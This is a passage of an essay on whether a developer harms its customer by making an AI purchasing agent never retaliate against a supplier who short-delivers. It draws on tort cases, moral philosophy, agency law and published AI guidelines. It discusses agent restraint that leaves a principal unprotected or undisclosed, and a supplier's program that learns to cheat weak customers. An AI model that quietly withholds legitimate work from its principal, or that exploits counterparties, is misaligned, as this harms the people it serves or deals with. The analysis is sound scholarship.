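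These cases support only part of the argument. The decision to hold the decorator liable for the theft shows that a person can be responsible for a loss that someone else freely chose to cause, but it doesn't show that the decorator did the harm rather than allowed it. In *Rushbond*, the court dismissed the question of whether to call the architect's conduct an act or an omission as "semantic bickering".

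### How likely the exploitation has to be

The House of Lords' decision in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970) makes it harder for the developer to shift responsibility to the counterparty. In 1962, three officers took a group of young offenders to an island in Poole Harbour and, on the facts the judges had to assume, went to bed and left them unsupervised. Seven escaped, took a yacht and ran it into another, whose owners sued the Home Office. The Lords had to decide only whether the officers could owe the owners a duty of care, and held that they could.

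The Home Office argued that nobody is responsible for what another person does, unless that person is their employee or acts on their behalf. Lord Reid replied that the claim was about the officers' own carelessness, not the young offenders' conduct. In his view, a later human act breaks the causal link unless it was very likely to happen, whether the act was innocent or criminal. But under Hart and Honoré's principle, even a probable act can break the link.

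Lord Reid used a lottery to explain why it isn't enough for an act to be foreseeable. Someone who buys a ticket can foresee winning a large prize, but nobody would call that the probable result. Suppose 5% of wholesalers would cheat a customer once they learned that her agent never retaliates. Mira, who has one wholesaler, probably won't be cheated. But a developer with 1,000 such customers, each with a different wholesaler, should expect about 50 of them to lose flour. The developer is more like the lottery's organiser, who knows that somebody will win, than like a ticket buyer. Since the developer chose one policy for all its customers, it seems fairer to judge it by the 50 expected losses than by Mira's small chance of being cheated.

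According to *Novus Actus and Beyond*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg also thought that the more predictable a person's behaviour is, voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the link. But he thought that when a slight stimulus is enough to set off an act, the person who does it is most of the explanation. If a wholesaler starts cheating as soon as it is safe, its predictability counts against the developer, but its greed explains most of what it did, which counts in the developer's favour. The developer would have a weaker defence if an honest wholesaler started cheating only because its rivals were cheating the same developer's customers and using the proceeds to undercut it.

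Mira might still lose a lawsuit. Lord Reid distinguished economic loss from damage to property, partly because competing traders are entitled to harm each other's interests.

### Opportunity, reason and encouragement

An unlocked door gives a thief an opportunity. Someone who offers to buy the stolen silver gives the thief a reason to take it, and someone who says the owner deserves to lose it encourages the theft.

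The encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law* suggests that people are responsible for more of what others do when they give them a reason to do it than when they give them only an opportunity. A man who stabs someone gives doctors a reason to operate, so even grossly incompetent treatment is less likely to relieve him of responsibility for the victim's death. If a dishonest police officer comes to a house after a burglary and pockets a wallet while pretending to look for clues, the burglar gave him only an opportunity, and courts are unlikely to hold the burglar responsible for that theft.

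It is hard to tell from the money alone whether the refusal to retaliate harms Mira or merely leaves her unprotected. If the wholesaler was sure that Mira's agent would cancel the promotion in response, it expected to lose $3,000 by cheating. Under the policy it expects to gain $1,000. A rival bakery could produce the same change by paying the wholesaler $4,000 to cheat Mira and accept the loss of the promotion. But the rival would be buying the short delivery, which gives the wholesaler a new reason to cheat. The developer's policy only removes a reason not to cheat, because the short delivery was already worth $1,000 to the wholesaler before any loss from retaliation.

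This makes the policy more like the unlocked door, which also removes reasons not to steal, such as the noise of breaking in. Publishing the policy is like pinning a note to the door saying it is unlocked, since it informs thieves who would never have tried the handle. Unlike the note, the announcement also informs people with a good reason to know, such as bakeries choosing an agent.

A developer can announce that its agent never retaliates without encouraging anyone to cheat, for example by adding that the agent weighs deliveries, withholds payment for missing goods and reports fraud. Advertising to suppliers that its agents "never make trouble over a delivery" would come much closer to encouraging cheating, even if the developer meant only that the agents were polite.

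### Foreseeing exploitation without intending it

The developer may foresee a harm without intending it, like the owner of Dworkin's second missile shield. The chapter *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* distinguishes the effects a person acts to bring about from the side effects the person merely expects. If the developer secretly owned the wholesaler, and made its agents meek so that the wholesaler could deliver less, it would intend the short deliveries and have little excuse for blaming the wholesaler's choice.

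Intention strengthens the link between an act and its result, even when the victim makes the later choice. *Novus Actus and Beyond* describes a man who stood to inherit from his victim and wanted him to drink himself to death. He secretly drugged the victim for months to make him doubt his sanity, then one evening encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky. The victim knew what he was drinking, but the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. The article explains that someone who aims at a forbidden result already has every reason not to act, so it is fair to hold them responsible even if the result happens in a surprising way.

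A person who foresees a harm but doesn't intend it has a weaker reason to hold back, and the strength of that reason depends on how likely and serious the harm is. Other considerations, such as the protection the policy gives honest wholesalers, can outweigh it. But a lack of intention doesn't by itself remove responsibility. In *Dorset Yacht*, Lord Reid relied on an 1889 Scottish case about a promoter who had advertised that a balloon would come down at a recreation ground. It landed in a nearby field, and the crowd rushed in, broke fences and ruined the crops. The promoter said he hadn't wanted the crowd there. The court still allowed the claim to proceed, because if his advertisement had naturally drawn the crowd, he could not disclaim responsibility for it. A published policy that draws dishonest wholesalers is similar if their response is equally predictable.

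### When the counterparty is a program

Suppose the wholesaler leaves its deliveries to a program that searches for the most profitable move. The program sends Mira one sack too few, nothing happens, and soon it is shorting her order every week. Nobody at the wholesaler has heard of the policy or decided to cheat.

It is doubtful whether this search counts as a free, deliberate and informed act. *Causation in the Law* observes that criminal courts distinguish direct from indirect causes only when the step in between is a human act. Someone who kills with a spring-gun, a gun rigged to fire when a person disturbs it, has killed directly, even if the mechanism leaves something to chance. If the wholesaler's program is a mechanism of this kind, its search can't break the causal link between the policy and Mira's loss. Strangely, the developer would then have a weaker defence when its customers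 are cheated by a program than when they are cheated by a person.

But people may not see the program as a mere mechanism. Summers reports that they tend to regard intentional acts as robust causes, which would have produced the same result even if circumstances had been somewhat different. A breeze revives a fire only if it blows at the right moment, but someone determined to burn the forest can come back with more petrol. A program that keeps trying until something works is similarly persistent, whether or not it has intentions. The burning-bracken experiments compared people with wind and lightning, so we can't infer from them how participants would judge such a program.

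Even if the program resembles a natural hazard, somebody owns it. If a butcher's assistant carelessly leaves the shop door open and a neighbour's dog eats the sausages, nobody thinks the dog made a free choice, but the neighbour may be responsible along with the assistant. The wholesaler is in the neighbour's position, except that it also keeps what its program takes.

Responsibility also depends on when the wholesaler made its decisions. If it started the program before the developer adopted the policy, no human choice comes between the policy and the first short delivery. If it started the program afterwards, knowing how the program treats customers who don't retaliate, its choice was as free as if it had held back the sacks by hand. Once its staff notice the shortages and leave the program running, they can't claim that nobody decided to cheat.

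The program's supplier may also be responsible, especially if it trained the program to exploit weak customers and didn't tell the wholesaler. Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, so neither the wholesaler nor its supplier could use that defense. The law still lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability. It also lets them present evidence that others were at fault, according to a summary by AGORA, an archive of AI laws. Mira's developer could therefore still argue that the wholesaler was at fault.

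English law appears to lead in the same direction, though with less certainty. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on harm caused by AI. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot be liable itself. According to the summary in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. The statement doesn't bind any court, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*, commenting on an earlier draft, noted that courts may have to decide whether an AI tool's autonomous actions can break the chain of causation and free its maker from liability.

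The same company might also have supplied the model behind both agents. It would then have built the agent that looks for weaknesses as well as the agent with the weakness, so it could not blame an unrelated exploiter.

### Sharing responsibility

When many parties are involved, each can try to blame another. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company deploying it could have required approval for purchases, the user could have declined to delegate shopping, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct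 harm an agentic AI system causes, which allows several to be accountable for the same harm.

One person's responsibility doesn't shrink as another's grows. *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a man who pays someone else to kill his enemy. The killer contributes as much to the death as if nobody had paid him, and the man who paid is still responsible even though he didn't do the killing himself. In common-law countries, anyone who contributes substantially to causing a loss is normally responsible for all of it. If a court held both the wholesaler and the developer liable for Mira's $1,500, she could recover the full amount from either, but not from both.

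The wholesaler and the developer would still be answering for different things. According to a summary of *Stansbie v Troman*, the thief's deliberate act caused the loss if we are asking about the thief's liability, and the decorator's negligence caused it if we are asking about the decorator's. Mira can likewise complain that the wholesaler kept flour she had paid for, and that the developer made it safe for the wholesaler to do so. The wholesaler may deserve far more blame, since it meant to take the flour and the developer had a decent reason for its policy. But the developer needs its own defence, such as that it took away nothing that protected her, or that it warned her in time to protect herself.

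## Whether the loss can be justified if it is done to the principal

Even if all five premises are true, and Mira's developer harmed her by making her agent unwilling to retaliate, the developer may still have acted rightly. A surgeon who amputates an infected leg does harm, and so does a witness whose honest evidence sends someone to prison. The reasons against doing harm may be especially strong, but stronger reasons can outweigh them.

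Philosophers disagree about how good a justification the developer needs. Quinn suggested that the special reason against doing harm might not apply when our part in the harm is distant and somebody else's wrongdoing causes it more directly. The wholesaler's wrongdoing caused Mira's loss more directly, so on this view the developer could defend itself as if it had only allowed the loss. William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen reject Quinn's suggestion in *The Paralysis Argument* (2019). They imagine an arms dealer who could sell weapons to a dictator. The dictator will use them to murder civilians, and will buy them elsewhere if the dealer refuses. It still seems that the dealer should refuse, because selling would mean taking an active part in the murders. Few people would judge the seller of a purchasing agent so harshly, but the example shows that somebody else's wrongdoing isn't always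 an excuse.

### Consent

Mira has little to complain about if she understood the policy and chose it anyway. Telling her that the agent "never retaliates" would not be enough, because a busy baker could take that to mean only that it is polite. She would also need to know that suppliers may find out about the policy, that some may then send less than she ordered, and that she can still cancel the promotion herself or have deliveries weighed.

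Mira's acceptance of the terms of service is weak evidence that she knew any of this. If the only relevant sentence in them is that the agent "follows our usage policies", her acceptance shows that she wanted the agent, not that she knowingly risked $1,500 a season. A short notice of that risk when she first connects the agent to her suppliers would be much stronger evidence. An update that stops the agent from retaliating needs a new notice, because she chose the agent when it still retaliated.

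The principal also needs an alternative. If every developer has the same policy, her agreement shows only that she prefers such an agent to none. A setting she can change would make her consent more meaningful.

The wholesaler can read a public notice as easily as Mira can. The developer could instead let each bakery choose privately and publish only that the choice exists. A bakery that chose restraint could then keep most of its protection, as long as enough other agents still retaliated. But if too many bakeries chose restraint, wholesalers would start cheating them all, including those that never agreed to it.

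### What a human agent would owe Mira

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the common-law duties of brokers, buyers and others who act for someone else. These agents must act loyally for the principal's benefit, use the care and competence normal for agents in their position, and pass on information the principal would want. They must follow the principal's lawful instructions, but they have no duty to break the law.

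A human buyer who disliked threatening people could work for Mira without being disloyal if they told her so at the start, but not if they kept quiet about it to stay friends with the wholesaler. The buyer's competence would depend on what other buyers do. If others normally cancel promotions over missing flour, a buyer who never does may be doing the job badly, unless Mira accepted this. Mira could also lawfully tell the buyer to cancel the promotion.

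A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. But under the *Restatement*, the consent counts only if the agent acted in good faith, disclosed the important facts and dealt fairly with the principal. If this test applied to developers, a developer that buried its policy in the terms of service would fail it.

Agency law probably doesn't apply directly. The American Law Institute regards computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents, and a company that sells software doesn't usually owe its customers a duty of loyalty. Legal scholars have therefore used agency law mainly as a guide to designing and regulating AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt uses it to identify problems with loyalty and with principals who know less than their agents. He warns that the usual remedies, such as monitoring and incentives, may not work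 well on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), Mark Riedl and Deven Desai argue that computer scientists have thought a lot about getting an agent to do what its principal wants, but too little about loyalty and the third parties the agent deals with.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents should be loyal to their principals but refuse to break the law for them. This would rule out many forms of retaliation, but an agent could still cancel a promotion that either side is free to end. A developer that forbids lawful retaliation too is asking Mira to accept less than she could expect from a law-abiding human buyer, so it has more to explain to her.

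A developer's own promises can create something like a duty of loyalty. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published before the company rewrote that document in October 2026, describes a public commitment to optimise model responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. A company with such a commitment could justify a ban on retaliation by its benefits to users, but it would have more trouble justifying a ban meant mainly to avoid lawsuits against itself.

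### Gains at other people's expense

A principal has no claim to gains that depend on wronging someone. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from OpenAI's new guidance in which a traveller tells ChatGPT to get a $150 ticket-change fee waived by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for people who have lost a relative. ChatGPT must not invent a death, and should instead admit that it failed and ask whether the traveller is willing to pay. The traveller ends up $150 worse off than with a dishonest agent, but the airline was entitled to the money.

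The same goes for wrongful retaliation. Suppose Mira's old agent got the wholesaler to deliver all her flour by threatening to post false stories about rats in its warehouse. If an update stops the threats and the deliveries shrink, Mira is worse off, and perhaps the developer made her so. But the update took away only a power she should never have had. The wholesaler still owes her the flour, and she can try to get it in other ways.

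The loss is harder to justify when the retaliation would be lawful. The agreement lets Mira end the promotion, she would bear part of the cost herself, and a wholesaler that cheats her can hardly complain when she stops doing it a favour. The developer therefore can't say it is protecting the wholesaler's rights.

The developer can say that Mira's freedom to do something doesn't entitle her to its help. She may write an angry letter to a supplier, but a secretarial service may decline to type it. This is a good answer to a new customer who knows about the policy, but a worse one to a customer who has already paid for a year of an agent that cancels promotions.

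The developer might also argue that agents can't reliably tell fair threats from unfair ones. Checking whether the threatened act is lawful isn't enough, because someone who knows about a politician's affair may lawfully tell a newspaper but commits blackmail by demanding money to keep quiet. Mira's agent would be asking only for flour she has paid for, which is very different from blackmail. It would be much less reasonable for the agent to threaten the promotion to make the wholesaler sack a driver who was rude to her. If an agent often confuses such cases, a ban on all threats may be the best available rule. But this justification ends once agents can tell the cases apart, so a developer that relies on it should keep testing whether newer models still need the ban.

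### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, but not to represent that side's interests. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want without violating the safety codes that protect other people. Claude should be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return. This guidance on dealing with other parties contains no general ban on retaliation.

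Anthropic's guidance on persuasion does not clearly rule out a fair threat either. It bars Claude from manipulating users against their own interests, including by issuing threats, whatever the business deploying it wants. That rule protects Mira because she is the user, but it does not cover her wholesaler. More generally, Claude may appeal to people's self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. A truthful warning that the promotion is at risk might meet that standard.

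Anthropic wants Claude to basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, so an agent that will never cancel can't bluff by telling the wholesaler that it might. But Claude may keep its intentions to itself. If nobody has published the policy, the wholesaler may not know whether Claude would cancel, and Mira keeps some protection.

Anthropic also says that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe, and counts failing to complete legitimate business tasks as a downside. By that standard, the company can't assume restraint has no downside just because the agent did nothing. Claude should say which parts of a task it won't do, rather than quietly doing them badly, and tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. If Mira asks it to keep her suppliers honest by every lawful means and it is unwilling to threaten them, it should tell her so before any flour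 goes missing.

On the other hand, Anthropic considers direct harms generally worse than harms that Claude makes possible through someone else's free choice. In its example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches lockpicking to a future burglar. An agent that mistakenly cancels an honest wholesaler's promotion harms the wholesaler directly, while one that never cancels at most makes it easier for others to cheat. This ranking therefore favours restraint, but it may also lead a developer to care too much about keeping its agent blameless and too little about what happens to Mira.

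On 29 October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document is now organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the people affected and following professional norms.

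None of these values itself bans retaliation, and they could conflict in Mira's case. If she wants the promotion cancelled, faithfulness to her intent is a reason to cancel it, while concern for the wholesaler may be a reason not to. Professional norms could support either course, depending on how buyers in the flour trade behave.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on how to handle such instructions. OpenAI doesn't want a model to decide privately what someone "really" wants. The model can point out that a user may regret an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it. This suggests that Mira's agent should tell her that cancelling will cost $500 and recover no flour, and then do as she says. Mowshowitz also notes a rule against getting round restrictions by delegation, so an agent that may not retaliate may not get another agent to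 do it either.

OpenAI also lets users override some of its rules but not others. A ban that Mira could lift would be much easier to justify to her than one that only OpenAI could change.

Another rule would limit Mira's protection even without a ban. When a user's instructions conflict, the later one overrides the earlier one. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate cake. The model checks whether they want to make an exception, and orders the cake if they do. Mowshowitz thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this, which would also help anyone trying to deter a wholesaler. Mira could tell her agent in January to cancel after any short delivery, but the wholesaler might expect her to change her mind in June, when the flour is already missing and cancelling would only cost her more. The less credible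 her threat would have been, the less protection she loses when a developer forbids it.

### When every policy hurts someone

Suppose that 1,000 bakeries each buy from a different wholesaler, and that 50 of these wholesalers cheat whenever it pays. All the wholesalers know how the bakeries' agents respond to a shortage, and accidental shortages occur in 5% of seasons. With Mira's figures for each bakery, the average losses per season are:

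| What the agents do | Bakeries lose | Honest wholesalers lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cancel | $100,000 | $190,000 | $290,000 |
| Cancel after a random 30% of shortages | $82,500 | $57,000 | $139,500 |
| Never cancel | $146,250 | $0 | $146,250 |

Never cancelling is easy to justify over always cancelling, which mistakenly punishes many honest wholesalers. It is harder to justify over the more forgiving policy, which has a slightly lower total and doesn't concentrate the losses on 50 bakeries. With 45 or fewer cheats, never cancelling would have the lower total. A developer that justifies its policy as the lesser evil should therefore compare it with the mildest form of retaliation that still works. It also needs to know roughly how many wholesalers cheat, which nobody has measured.

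Someone who thinks that doing harm is especially bad can't settle the matter by adding up dollars, and has a strong reason against both policies. If the developer harms Mira by removing a deterrent, it would also harm an honest wholesaler by building an agent that punishes the wholesaler for an accident.

MacAskill and Mogensen show that the reasoning that might lead one to conclude the developer should build nothing also applies to ordinary acts, such as driving to the supermarket for milk. The driver slightly delays other people on the road. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which child they have. That child will affect many other people, and so will the child's descendants. Over the years, the trip will therefore cause some fatal road accidents and prevent others.

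The driver could ignore the deaths and the rescues if they cancelled out, but people who accept a constraint on doing harm usually think that saving one person doesn't make it acceptable to kill another. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with a pair of magic dice that you get $1 for rolling. A low total will save somebody's life, and a high one will kill somebody. It seems clear that you shouldn't roll. But going shopping is a similar gamble, so it seems that people should do as little as possible.

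MacAskill and Mogensen call this the paralysis argument. They treat the absurdity of paralysis as a problem for the principles that lead to it. They also show that the argument needs both the claim that doing harm is worse than allowing it and a further claim, which they take from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them. They propose avoiding paralysis by devoting one's life to improving the very long-term future, which they admit is extremely demanding.

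Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, explores the less drastic answer that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only if, judged beforehand, the action raises someone's risk of harm. The trip to the supermarket is as likely to save any particular stranger as to kill them, so on this view the driver may go.

A developer could try the same defence. Suppose that only 1% of wholesalers cheat. A bakery then loses an average of $89.25 a season if its agent never cancels, compared with $100 if it always cancels. Ten bakeries in 1,000 will still lose $1,500 each to a cheat, but if nobody can tell beforehand which ten, never cancelling was a good bet for all 1,000.

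The defence depends heavily on how one measures the risk. The policy raises Mira's chance of a shortage from 5% to nearly 6% but lowers her expected loss. Expected loss seems the better measure for money, because a dollar saved on the promotion is worth as much to her as a dollar of flour. But if 5% of wholesalers cheat, her expected loss rises to $146.25 and the defence fails on either measure. It also fails for any bakery the developer knows to be at special risk, such as one in a town whose only wholesaler is notorious for short deliveries.

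The developer can't excuse the loss by saying that the effects of training are too complicated to trace. What matters is whether it had reason to expect the loss. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a box full of millions of unknown mechanisms, with a button that will somehow leave a member of the audience dead. Anyone who knows this and presses the button has killed that person, even if they don't understand how the box works.

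MacAskill and Mogensen also doubt that improving everyone's prospects is enough to justify harm. They adapt Kamm's example of a self-driving ambulance that runs over a pedestrian when that saves more patients. In their version, everyone in town is equally likely to need the ambulance or to be in its way, so buying it improves everyone's chances of survival. They think using it still seems wrong, even if the town wanted it for an innocent reason, such as its efficiency, and even if the law required every vehicle to drive itself.

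The defence is more convincing when the harm is a financial loss, because money can make up for it. A fund that repaid bakeries for all missing flour would need an average of $146.25 a season from each bakery when 50 wholesalers cheat. No bakery would then suffer a large loss for the sake of the rest. But Mira can't cheaply prove a shortage to the fund or to a court, so the fund would attract false claims.

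### Whether it matters to Mira who did it

Kagan, Bennett and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith are sceptical of giving the distinction this much importance. If the flour is missing, Mira is $1,500 poorer whether the developer did this to her or merely allowed it, and she would presumably pay the same amount to avoid either. (Carlsmith also wrote significant parts of Anthropic's guidance for Claude. It isn't necessarily inconsistent for a sceptic to help write a document that treats direct harm as worse, since such a rule may have practical advantages.)

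On this view, the developer should consider the size and likelihood of the loss and the cost of preventing it. A developer that sold a new bakery a gentle agent would be as responsible as one that made an existing agent gentle, if the bakeries' losses and the cost of preventing them were the same. The developer could then decide mostly from the table of total losses, with some concern for how evenly the losses fall.

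Unruh (2020) argues in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* that behaviour can count as harming someone in two ways, by making a difference to how they fare or by contributing causally to their harm. Doing harm and allowing harm can make exactly the same difference. The sceptics are right, then, that no one can tell from Mira's bank balance which has happened, but the causal contribution may also matter.

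Quinn's explanation of why the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters resembles Woollard's point about ownership. Without a strong constraint on doing harm, you would have no real authority over your own body, which would in effect belong to everyone. Their reply doesn't require that being killed is worse for the victim than being left to die, so pointing out that the two losses are equal doesn't refute it.

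The reply applies less clearly to money lost in trade. A thief who takes $1,500 from Mira's till takes something that belongs to her. If a rival bakery opens across the street and she loses $1,500 in sales, the rival has caused her loss, but it hasn't taken anything that belonged to her. People don't generally think the rival needs an especially strong justification for competing with her.

The wholesaler is more like the thief, because Mira had paid for the flour. The developer is harder to classify. It took no flour or money from her, and she doesn't own the wholesaler's fear of retaliation any more than she owns her customers' loyalty. But if she had paid for an agent that would retaliate, the developer took away something she had a right to, and Quinn's argument has some force.

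Even then, money matters less to a person's independence than their body does. Most people find taxation to help others much easier to accept than compulsory organ donation. A developer that exposes Mira to a small loss to protect honest wholesalers is using her business for their benefit, but it isn't treating her as common property. Quinn wants to protect Mira's say over what belongs to her. A developer can respect that by telling her about the policy and letting her change it, which costs far less than compensating her for her losses.
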